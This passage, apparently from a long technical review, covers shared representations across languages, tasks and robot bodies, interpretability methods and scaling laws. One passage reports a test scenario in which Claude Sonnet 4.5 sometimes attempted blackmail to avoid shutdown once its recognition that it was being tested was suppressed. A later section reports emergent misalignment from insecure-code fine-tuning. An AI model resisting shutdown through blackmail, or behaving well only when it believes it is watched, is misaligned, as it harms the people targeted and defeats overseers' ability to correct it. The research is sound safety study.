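The method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce their outputs using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise. Anthropic traced which features lead the model to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. It found language-independent features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features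 that track the language. Of the 27 features it classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

Interventions support this account. In prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", or one language's features with another's, also changed the answer as expected. The researchers had to amplify the synonym features to about four times their normal strength before the answer changed, and they used six times in the main experiment. This suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

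To see how general the sharing is, Anthropic recorded which features were active for a paragraph and for its translation, then divided the number active for both by the number active for at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. The difference between the models is emergence with model size, not across tasks. Because the baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, the experiment shows that the model shares features between languages, but not how much of that sharing comes from training on the languages together.

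English still has a special role in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The multilingual features connect more strongly and directly to English answers, while answers in other languages depend more on features for words in those languages. This raises the possibility that the shared features exist because English dominates the training data.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training models on different mixtures of five languages. In 12-layer models, the share of English ranged from 90%, with 2.5% for each other language, to 20% for every language. Another model was trained on the other four languages without English.

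They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text sequences in which the feature is active. They rescaled H to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature scores 0 if it is active in only one, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. The average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output for every mixture, including the one without English. Shared features therefore don't require English or any dominant language.

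The four-layer models did not show the rise. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before the pattern appears, but these models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so their size may not be the reason. They also call the shared space a property of the architecture, but the evidence does not establish this, since every model in the comparison was trained on at least four languages.

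*Multilingual and Multi-Domain Representational Patterns Across Transformer-Based Models* (Del, 2024) found that representations of different languages became more alike in the middle layers, while representations of text from different domains, meaning topics and styles, stayed separate and often grew further apart. The model received no domain labels. It isn't obvious in advance which of these differences amounts to a different task, so whether we conclude that the network merges its tasks depends on whether we count languages or domains as tasks.

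Researchers have disagreed even about whether languages converge. Del describes two earlier studies of the same multilingual model. One found that its representations of different languages grew more alike through the layers, while the other found that they grew apart. He attributes the disagreement to the similarity scores the studies used and to how they turned a sentence into a single vector. In one of his own models, similarity between languages fell sharply in the later layers when measured with CKA, but not with two other measures.

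Sharing features across languages doesn't always benefit every language. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained thousands of small models on one language or several, covering about 250 languages. Adding text in other languages improved performance on languages with little text, at best by as much as adding a third more text in the language itself. Performance on languages with plenty of text got worse. The researchers think limited model capacity is the likely cause of this negative transfer.

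### Many instructions

A single language model can also train on many tasks written as instructions, such as "Summarise this article" or "Is this review positive?". Projects from 2021 showed that this can help with tasks outside the training set. Google's FLAN project tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on about 60 datasets and tested it on kinds of task it had left out. The tuned model did better than the untuned one on most of them, but the same procedure made models with eight billion parameters or fewer perform worse. T0, a much smaller model of a different design, with 11 billion parameters, also benefited.

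The third project, Muppet, found that training a model on a few extra datasets made it perform worse after fine-tuning on a task of interest. The extra training helped only with more than about 15 datasets, and the benefit then grew with their number.

Muppet's threshold isn't comparable to the one for in-context regression, because a task in Muppet is a whole dataset with thousands of varied questions, while a task in regression is a list of weights. A dataset of history and science questions could also be split by subject and counted as two tasks without changing any examples.

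It is also hard to know whether a task left out of instruction tuning is new to the model. FLAN's control was the untuned model, which had already trained on a huge amount of web text, including summaries, translations and quizzes with answers. Instruction tuning may therefore teach a model to recognise a request for something it can already do, which is useful but different from learning a new skill.

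### Reinforcement learning on one subject or several

More recent comparisons use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, training it on one subject at a time. The table shows some of the results for the base version, which has had no instruction tuning. In Countdown, a number game, the model must reach a target using each given number exactly once.

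| Training data | MATH500 | Countdown | Coding average | Puzzle average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 1.1 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| General mathematics | 76.0 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 24.1 |
| Countdown | 67.2 | 76.6 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Both | 72.0 | 53.8 | 64.2 | 22.4 |

Training on Countdown alone more than halved the coding score, but adding general mathematics prevented nearly all of that drop. The model trained on both scored slightly higher at coding than the one trained only on general mathematics, although neither dataset contains programming. On each kind of mathematics, however, it did worse than the model trained only on that kind.

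Some of these changes have less to do with reasoning than with answering in the right form. On the Zebra logic puzzles, the base model scored 0.3%. After training only on code, it scored 31.2%, almost the same as the instruction-tuned version without any reinforcement learning (31.5%). The base model could probably already solve some of the puzzles but failed to give the answer as the test required, since learning to program is unlikely to make a model solve logic puzzles a hundred times as often. Li, Pan and colleagues report that mismatched answer templates severely lowered scores elsewhere in their experiments.

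*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five specialist models, each trained on one subject, with a single model trained on all five. The subjects are mathematics, coding, science, following instructions, and using software tools as an agent. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters. The mixed model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400. The mixed model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine tests, and lost on both coding tests and one science test. When each specialist trained for only 200 steps, so that the five together matched the mixed model's 1,000, the mixed model scored 4.15 points higher on average.

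The most interesting result is in tool use, where the model scored 50.1 on a test of calling software functions after the initial fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on any one of the other four subjects left the score between 49.6 and 50.6. Training on tool use alone raised it to 59.1, and training on all five subjects together raised it to 60.7. About 12% of the mixed data concerned tool use, so the mixed model had the equivalent of roughly 120 steps of tool-use training, compared with 400 for the model trained on tool use alone. The other subjects seem to help only when the model also practises using tools.

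This result resembles the tasks in small transformers that are much easier to learn alongside another task, but it is a far weaker case, because the specialist learned the task well and the 1.6-point gap could be noise between runs. The specialists also aren't true single-task models, because they all started from a model already fine-tuned on 14 million examples from many subjects. GenBERT caused the same problem in the span-head experiments.

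Another result in the same paper suggests that the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning on all the subjects together. The researchers combined the weights of the five finished specialists using a fixed procedure that needs no more training. One merged model scored 61.7 on tool use, higher than both the tool specialist and the mixed model, and averaged 61.0 over all nine tests, compared with 61.2 for the mixed model. As with the monolingual models, separately trained networks were compatible, though here they also shared a starting point.

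Models can also train on open-ended conversation and mathematics together with little loss in either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that when chat prompts replaced half of the mathematics prompts, the model kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains in conversation. Here too, joint training wasn't essential, since training on chat prompts alone, with a second model to score the answers, improved both mathematics and conversation.

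### Robots that learn from other bodies

In robotics, the tasks in a model's training data may come from different kinds of robot. The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled data from 22 kinds of robot and tested one robot on skills that were absent from its own data but present in another robot's. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about three times as often as a similar model trained without it. Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the other robot's data.

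In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot can learn from people in the same way. Most of the team worked at Physical Intelligence, which developed the model they used, π0.5. The model takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements.

People wearing cameras recorded 14 hours of video of four activities. The researchers estimated the wearers' hand positions and converted them into the kind of movement data a robot arm produces. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of human video and robot data from the most similar activity. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on the robot data alone.

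| Activity | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole job, and the other rows give the share of items it handled correctly. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials. The dresser result, a rise from 25% to 50%, is about 1.7 standard errors with 20 trials per condition and 2.4 with 40, so it is fairly weak on its own. The spice rack result is stronger, at 2.7 standard errors or more.

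The egg result is the best example of a transferred skill. The control could pick up eggs and put them in a carton, but it placed them almost at random because its data never included sorting. In the two tidying activities, the human video came from the room where the robot was tested, so some of the improvement there may come from familiarity with the room. Training on video of people doing something unrelated in the same room would help test this.

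Kareer and colleagues use "emergence" for the effect of pre-training. They repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and activity, and with a final version that added data from other types of robot. Human video gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, but clear benefits at 75% and above. On the dresser task, it may have made performance worse at the lower levels. Each level had its own control without human video, so these differences don't simply reflect better overall robot performance. On the egg task, more varied pre-training barely improved the control but greatly increased the gain from human video.

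This design is stronger than most in this area, and its results fit the finding that networks need enough varied tasks before they generalise to new ones. But a smaller fraction of the combinations presumably also meant less robot data. Training on the same number of hours of data from fewer combinations would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Kareer and colleagues averaged the model's last-layer outputs for each observation and plotted them with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Human and robot data formed separate groups in models with little pre-training but overlapped in models with more varied pre-training, even though every model had been fine-tuned on the same data. The researchers conclude that the model develops representations that don't depend on the body.

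The plots are consistent with that, but t-SNE distorts distances, and the paper gives no numerical score for the overlap. It also reports no intervention, so it can't rule out that better pre-training produced both the overlap and the transfer without one causing the other. Swapping human activations for robot ones, as Zhou and colleagues did with languages, would test whether the robot's movements depend on the shared part of the representation.

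### More human video, the same robot data

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from a different group, pre-trained two kinds of robot model on a fixed set of about 350 hours of robot data and up to 1,850 hours of human video. One was a vision-language-action model like π0.5, and the other also learned to predict future video. In every run, 75% of the training samples came from people and 25% from robots, so only the size of the pool of human video changed.

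Going from 1% to 100% of the human video reduced the error in predicting how a real robot's wrists move through space by about 20% in both models. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the finer movements do not transfer because human and robot hands differ too much and the estimates of human finger positions are too inaccurate.

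The effect on the robot's performance was small. After further training on a simulated robot, the first model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the second's from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 trials per condition, these rises amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. Each is about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors if we treat the trials as independent, though the evidence is stronger because both models improved.

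The scaling comparison also has no run trained on robot data alone. At the 1% level, the model had about 18 hours of human video and repeated it for three quarters of its training. Using the full set therefore reduces repetition as well as adding experience, and the 1% model may have been worse than one trained without any human video. The baseline without pre-training can't rule this out, because it also lacks the robot pre-training.

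Yuan and colleagues also report that variety in the human video matters. Models trained on video from one dataset had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models trained on a similar amount from several. The gap is surprisingly large, given that a hundredfold increase in the amount of video changed the error by only 20%. The paper is unclear about what differed between these runs. It first describes the single-dataset models as also trained on robot data, then attributes part of the gap to a difference in robot supervision. If those models had less robot data, or none, that could explain most of the gap.

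## What an interpreter can conclude from a shared representation

Multilingual and robot models show that large networks often represent the inputs of different tasks in similar ways. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that. They may infer that another head's output explains an answer, or that the network uses whatever information a probe can find. They may also infer that a component involved in several tasks does the same job in each, or that tasks with a common representation will change together in further training. All four inferences are sometimes right, but each needs a different check.

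### Reading an activation through a different output

The span head trained on DROP helped explain the other head's answer because it picked out numbers whose vectors affected that answer. Most language models have only one output head, so researchers instead apply that head to activations from earlier layers. A method called the logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activation by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may store the same information along different directions.

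Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a "Jacobian lens", which they applied to Anthropic's Claude models:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation, W is the final matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W. J estimates how a small change in h would alter the last layer's activations at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

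Suppose unit 1 of the last layer promotes the word "spider" and unit 2 promotes "ant", and the layers between a middle layer and the last one swap the two units. An activation of (1, 0) in the middle layer then makes the model more likely to write "ant". The logit lens would give "spider", but the Jacobian lens gives "ant" because its matrix J includes the swap.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This plausibly explains how the model gets to 8, but the explanation is faithful only if the answer depends on the "spider" content. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, and the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, the model's top choice after the swap was the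 answer expected for the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

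Predicting the model's answer should not be a readout's only goal. The tuned lens, a related method, fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step. A readout of "8" would predict the output well but would not reveal the intermediate step, "spider".

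Other methods produce whole sentences. In Patchscopes and similar techniques, the researcher inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets the model complete it. In more recent methods, researchers train a model to answer questions about activations, or to describe an activation in enough detail that a second model can reconstruct it. These methods can express relations that a list of single tokens can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they carry a greater risk of confabulation. For example, a describing model might describe the activation above as "a spider, which has eight legs", but it could have added the eight legs from its own knowledge, even if the original model had not yet worked out the number.

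A researcher checking a description of an activation has to test each claim in it separately. If changing "spider" to "ant" in the activation produced a new description, that would show that the description depends on the animal, but not that the activation also held the number of legs or that the original model used either fact.

Even a faithful readout may explain only part of the behaviour. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the lens gave words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of directions for such words, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but it still didn't attempt blackmail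 in the other 167 runs.

### Information that is present but unused

Probe accuracy doesn't show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. If a network stores a number in two units, a and b, but computes its answer from a alone, a probe can still read the number perfectly from b, even though changing b has no effect on the answer. Both units always hold the right number, so an interpreter has to intervene on them to find out which one the network uses.

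Whether a real model uses a piece of information can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, followed by different kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often across the tasks. The researchers then swapped its direction for that of "French" at the question's tokens. When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

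These results come from only eight passages, but they were consistent. The model could not have continued the text without knowing its language, so it must have got this information from somewhere else, perhaps from the passage itself, where the researchers had changed nothing. A failed intervention therefore rules out only one copy of the information, in one place, for one task.

In another test, the model read text broken into lines of similar length, and line length appeared in the lens only when the model was asked about it. When the model continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Swapping all the values in the forties for values in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. An interpreter who studied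 only the question would have found a line-length representation and might have wrongly assumed that the model also uses it for line breaks.

Most of what a probe picks up may also be irrelevant to the answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unstated intermediate results by averaging activations from prompts that implied them. They then split each probe into a combination of lens directions, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the change from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

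A multi-task network can use information differently for different tasks, so an interpreter has to repeat the intervention and its baseline for every task the claim covers.

### When one component affects several tasks

If deleting a unit or an attention head harms several tasks, it may do something they all need, or the tasks may have nothing in common except the space they use. Networks can represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

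Two units can represent three features: "the text is French" along (1, 0), "the number is odd" along (−0.5, 0.87), and "this is a quotation" along (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can detect French by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0) and setting negative results to zero. The dot product is 1 for French and −0.5 for either of the other features. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If an odd number appears in a quotation, the two vectors add up to (−1, 0), and those two features register at half their normal strength.

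Deleting the first unit would erase the French signal and weaken the other two by a quarter. An experimenter would see three tasks get worse and might conclude that they share a component, even though the unit carries a different feature for each. The neurons that served two unrelated composite tasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiments may be a case of this, though the researchers did not specifically test for superposition.

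A better test moves content between tasks. Suppose two tasks both depend on a number. The experimenter records a component's output in the first task when the number is 7, and inserts it into the second task when the number is 4. If the component does the same job in both, the second task's answer should now be the one for 7. An answer that is merely wrong would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues describe the reverse problem, fractured representations, in which separate components do what looks like one job.

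Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on representations of single concepts, using 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words. For example, they asked for the capital, language and continent of France, and replaced the "France" direction with "China" in the same way each time. Every part of the network that used the direction should then have treated the country as China. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Requiring the answer to rank first is stricter than the criterion in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with capitals, which counted any rise in the answer's probability.

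The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may represent small numbers along other directions, or not use this kind of representation for them. So the results are strong evidence that the model uses a single representation of some concepts to answer several questions, but they don't support assuming this for every concept.

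### Task vectors

If a prompt contains the pairs "apple, red" and "banana, yellow" and then "lemon", a language model has to infer that it should name a colour. Researchers can often extract a single activation vector, called a task vector, from such a prompt and insert it while the model processes another prompt, making the model do the same task without examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt, which would make it more like a compressed example than a name for the task.

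In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression with 16 inputs, only four of which affected the answer. The relevant inputs were always one of four non-overlapping groups. A network that recognises the group has to estimate only four weights instead of up to 16.

At first, the network used the same general method for all four groups, and their activations overlapped. Then one group separated from the other three, and its error fell sharply. At this stage, replacing the activations of one of the three with the average activations of another raised the error little, but using the separated group's average raised it sharply. By the end of training, all four groups were separate, and any such replacement raised the error.

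Han and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time. Each group seemed to rely on a different set of heads, even though the groups needed the same calculation on different inputs. In a second network, trained on several kinds of regression, the linear, sparse linear and LeakyReLU tasks relied on the same heads, and their activations overlapped. (This network failed to learn quadratic regression, which Kim and colleagues' networks learned.) Han and colleagues conclude that the three tasks use the same algorithm. This is plausible because one method can solve all three fairly well, but removing heads doesn't show what they compute.

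Han and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of tasks. In one, the model had to find the first word of a certain type, such as a noun, in a sentence. In the other, it had to apply an unnamed logical operation to two binary numbers. To measure how clearly the activations identified the task, they took each prompt's ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the most common task among them was the right one. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.15.

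| Model | Word types: task identified | Word types: accuracy | Logic: task identified | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the early layers helps more, and Han and colleagues take these results as evidence that it does so because recognising the task is a major obstacle. But recognition can't be the whole explanation. With the better prompt, the activations identified the word-type tasks almost perfectly, yet accuracy rose by only nine percentage points. Fine-tuning the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on logic, and it could not have changed how clearly the tasks separated, because the separation was measured in a middle layer, before the retrained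 ones. A clear task vector therefore shows that the model can distinguish the tasks, but doesn't show whether it can do them.

### Which layers the tasks share

*Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) is the largest comparison of a multi-task language model with single-task controls. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 tasks together and on each task alone. They used CKA to compare each single-task model with the joint model and with the original Llama 2 on that task's inputs.

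The 32 layers of the joint model can be divided into three groups. Layers 1–9 are "shared" and hold general information, layers 10–15 are a transition to task-specific information, and layers 16–32 refine that information. In the transition layers, the joint model was very similar on each task to the model trained on that task alone. Activations in these layers also formed more distinct clusters by kind of task, and needed more dimensions to describe, than in the original Llama 2.

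The evidence that the early layers are shared is indirect. Zhao and colleagues call these layers shared mainly because the joint model is less similar to the single-task models there than the original Llama 2 was. They infer that training on many tasks made the joint model's early layers more general. But the joint model also trained for up to 100,000 steps on four processors, compared with up to 10,000 steps on one processor for each single-task model, so it may have processed up to 40 times as many examples. Its early layers may just have moved further from where they started. Training a single-task model for equally long would help separate these explanations.

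The high scores in the transition layers are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 has 4,096 units per layer, so Murphy and colleagues' approximate formula gives a CKA of about 0.80 for two unrelated random sets of activations on 1,000 inputs. Real activations are less spread out, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of a dataset and its score, so the bias may be smaller here. The bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues calculated CKA within one task at a time, so high scores on both translation and summarisation don't show whether the joint model represents the two tasks along the same directions.

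Zhao and colleagues couldn't identify any transition layers for seven tasks left out of training. The three-part division therefore describes how the model handles tasks it was trained on, and interpreters can't assume that it describes the network in general.

Zhao's later thesis, *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization* (2025), combines this study with others on text domains and on 33 languages. Zhao concludes that general models divide their representational space into specialised parts instead of forming one uniform representation. This fits Del's finding that domains stayed separate even where languages grew more alike. It also suggests asking which part of a layer the tasks share, instead of whether they share the layer.

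### A small part that many processes can use

Gurnee and colleagues report that about 25 of their lens's directions are usually active at a given position in the middle layers, and that these never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Yet many later parts of the network are unusually sensitive to them. The feed-forward layers amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but do not especially amplify the output directions of individual neurons.

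A few attention heads seem to specialise in copying the content of a shared representation between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported a concept artificially inserted into its activations in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Switching off randomly chosen heads caused no such drop. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore appear to support many uses of the same content but not to be essential for predicting most ordinary text.

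Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this arrangement to a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain. For interpreting multi-task networks, it is more useful to know that CKA may largely miss the content that several tasks use if that content accounts for less than 10% of the variance, whether or not two networks represent it in the same way.

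The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is sometimes uninterpretable. It finds little in the first third of the network, either because there is little to find or because the method doesn't work there. Gurnee and colleagues found that the structure already exists before the model is trained to act as an assistant, but they don't know when in pre-training it appears. They mainly studied large models trained on general text, so we can't tell whether training on many tasks produces it.

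### From a single-task circuit to a multi-task network

Much of the detailed work on circuits uses small networks trained on one task. As of October 2026, no known study had taken a circuit from a single-task transformer and systematically looked for it in the same transformer after joint training, so the evidence is indirect.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that it is ambiguous to say two networks have "the same" circuit. The circuits might do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar places, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the weight or activation space. A finding can carry over in one of these respects but not in another.

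Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia language models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation over training in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Their positions in the network varied much more. All the models were trained on the same data, so this is the easiest case for carrying a result over from one network to another. Trott also cites other researchers who found similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages or combinations of languages, which is closer to the multi-task question.

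The small-network experiments suggest more caution. In Park's city experiments and the addition experiments by Both and colleagues, even a careful account of a single-task network's representation would have been a poor guide to the joint network's. Circuits for basic operations that nearly every task needs, such as attending to the previous token, are more likely to carry over, but an interpreter should still check that the circuit responds to the same interventions in the new network.

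### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Finally, an interpreter may not be able to predict from a shared representation how further training on one task will affect others. In Park's city network, all seven tasks seemed to draw on one map, yet training on distances to new cities didn't improve performance on the other tasks. By contrast, training a large language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in areas that seem unrelated.

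*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with a request for examples for a security course. The latest version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the references in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

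"Emergent" has another meaning here, that narrow fine-tuning has a broad effect. This isn't cross-task emergence, because the models had already been trained on every kind of text and there is no natural single-task control. A model trained only on code couldn't serve as that control, because it would have no opinions about dictators for fine-tuning to change.

Several groups have traced emergent misalignment to features that models already had before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. They were found using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few interpretable features. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features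 for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Amplifying single features in a normal model led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal.

This supports the inference that answers which depend on a shared feature will change together, since a narrow update to that feature could alter answers on many topics. But another result from Vetter and colleagues counts against it. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. So training a model on text closely linked to a shared feature does not always change how the model behaves.

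Nadaf tested the connection more directly in one model with 14 billion parameters. The model was given identical answers on four topics, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each topic. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. The equivalent subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap alone isn't enough to identify what training will change.

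Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from the weight updates, misalignment stayed at about 27%. A likely reason is that the subspace already existed, so training could still change how strongly the model activated it. This shows why it matters whether researchers look for sharing in the activations or in the weight changes.

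However, removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. This could mean that the narrow and broad behaviours depend on the same subspace, or that the edit prevented the model from learning any reckless behaviour. Nadaf also found that adding the subspace to an untouched model caused misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is less surprising, because the subspace came from instructions to treat the speaker as reckless.

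In the preprint, the control result that defines the phenomenon also failed to replicate. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than educational code did, but ordinary friendly chat pushed it further than either. These results come from one model and one author, and need independent replication.

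Researchers can find out whether tasks change together only by training a model on one and measuring the others. If the explanation involves a particular subspace, they also need to block that subspace during training and confirm that the model still learns the narrow task. The choice of test questions also matters. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, made models look normal on general tests, but the models were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

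## What cross-task effects mean for predicting capabilities

Developers and regulators often want to know what a large language model will be able to do before anyone trains it. They usually rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to small models and extend to larger ones. A common form, known as the Chinchilla law, predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

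L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers estimate the other constants from their training runs.

The formula includes the amount of training text but not its content, so it can't represent cross-task effects. In the experiments by Both and colleagues, training on MAX made multiplication at prime moduli easier to learn, but training on MAX and addition together made it harder. Results for separate tasks, or even pairs, may therefore not add up to the result for a mixture. A model large enough to learn a skill from one mixture may be too small to learn it from another.

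### The dispute over sudden abilities

Much of the debate about forecasting has been about emergence with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues stressed that such a threshold isn't a fixed property of the ability, since better training data could lower it.

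They also gave an example of a forecast that went wrong. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance on the same test without the architectural change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

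*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability p^L. The table shows this for a ten-step answer from four made-up models, each ten times the size of the one before.

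| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong steps halves each time, which is steady progress. But if the test counts only answers that are entirely correct, the smallest model seems unable to do the task at all. On a test with 100 questions, it would more likely than not score zero.

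Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the original metric but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tests used those metrics. Their LaMDA result is more convincing. The model's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they rescored the same tests with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

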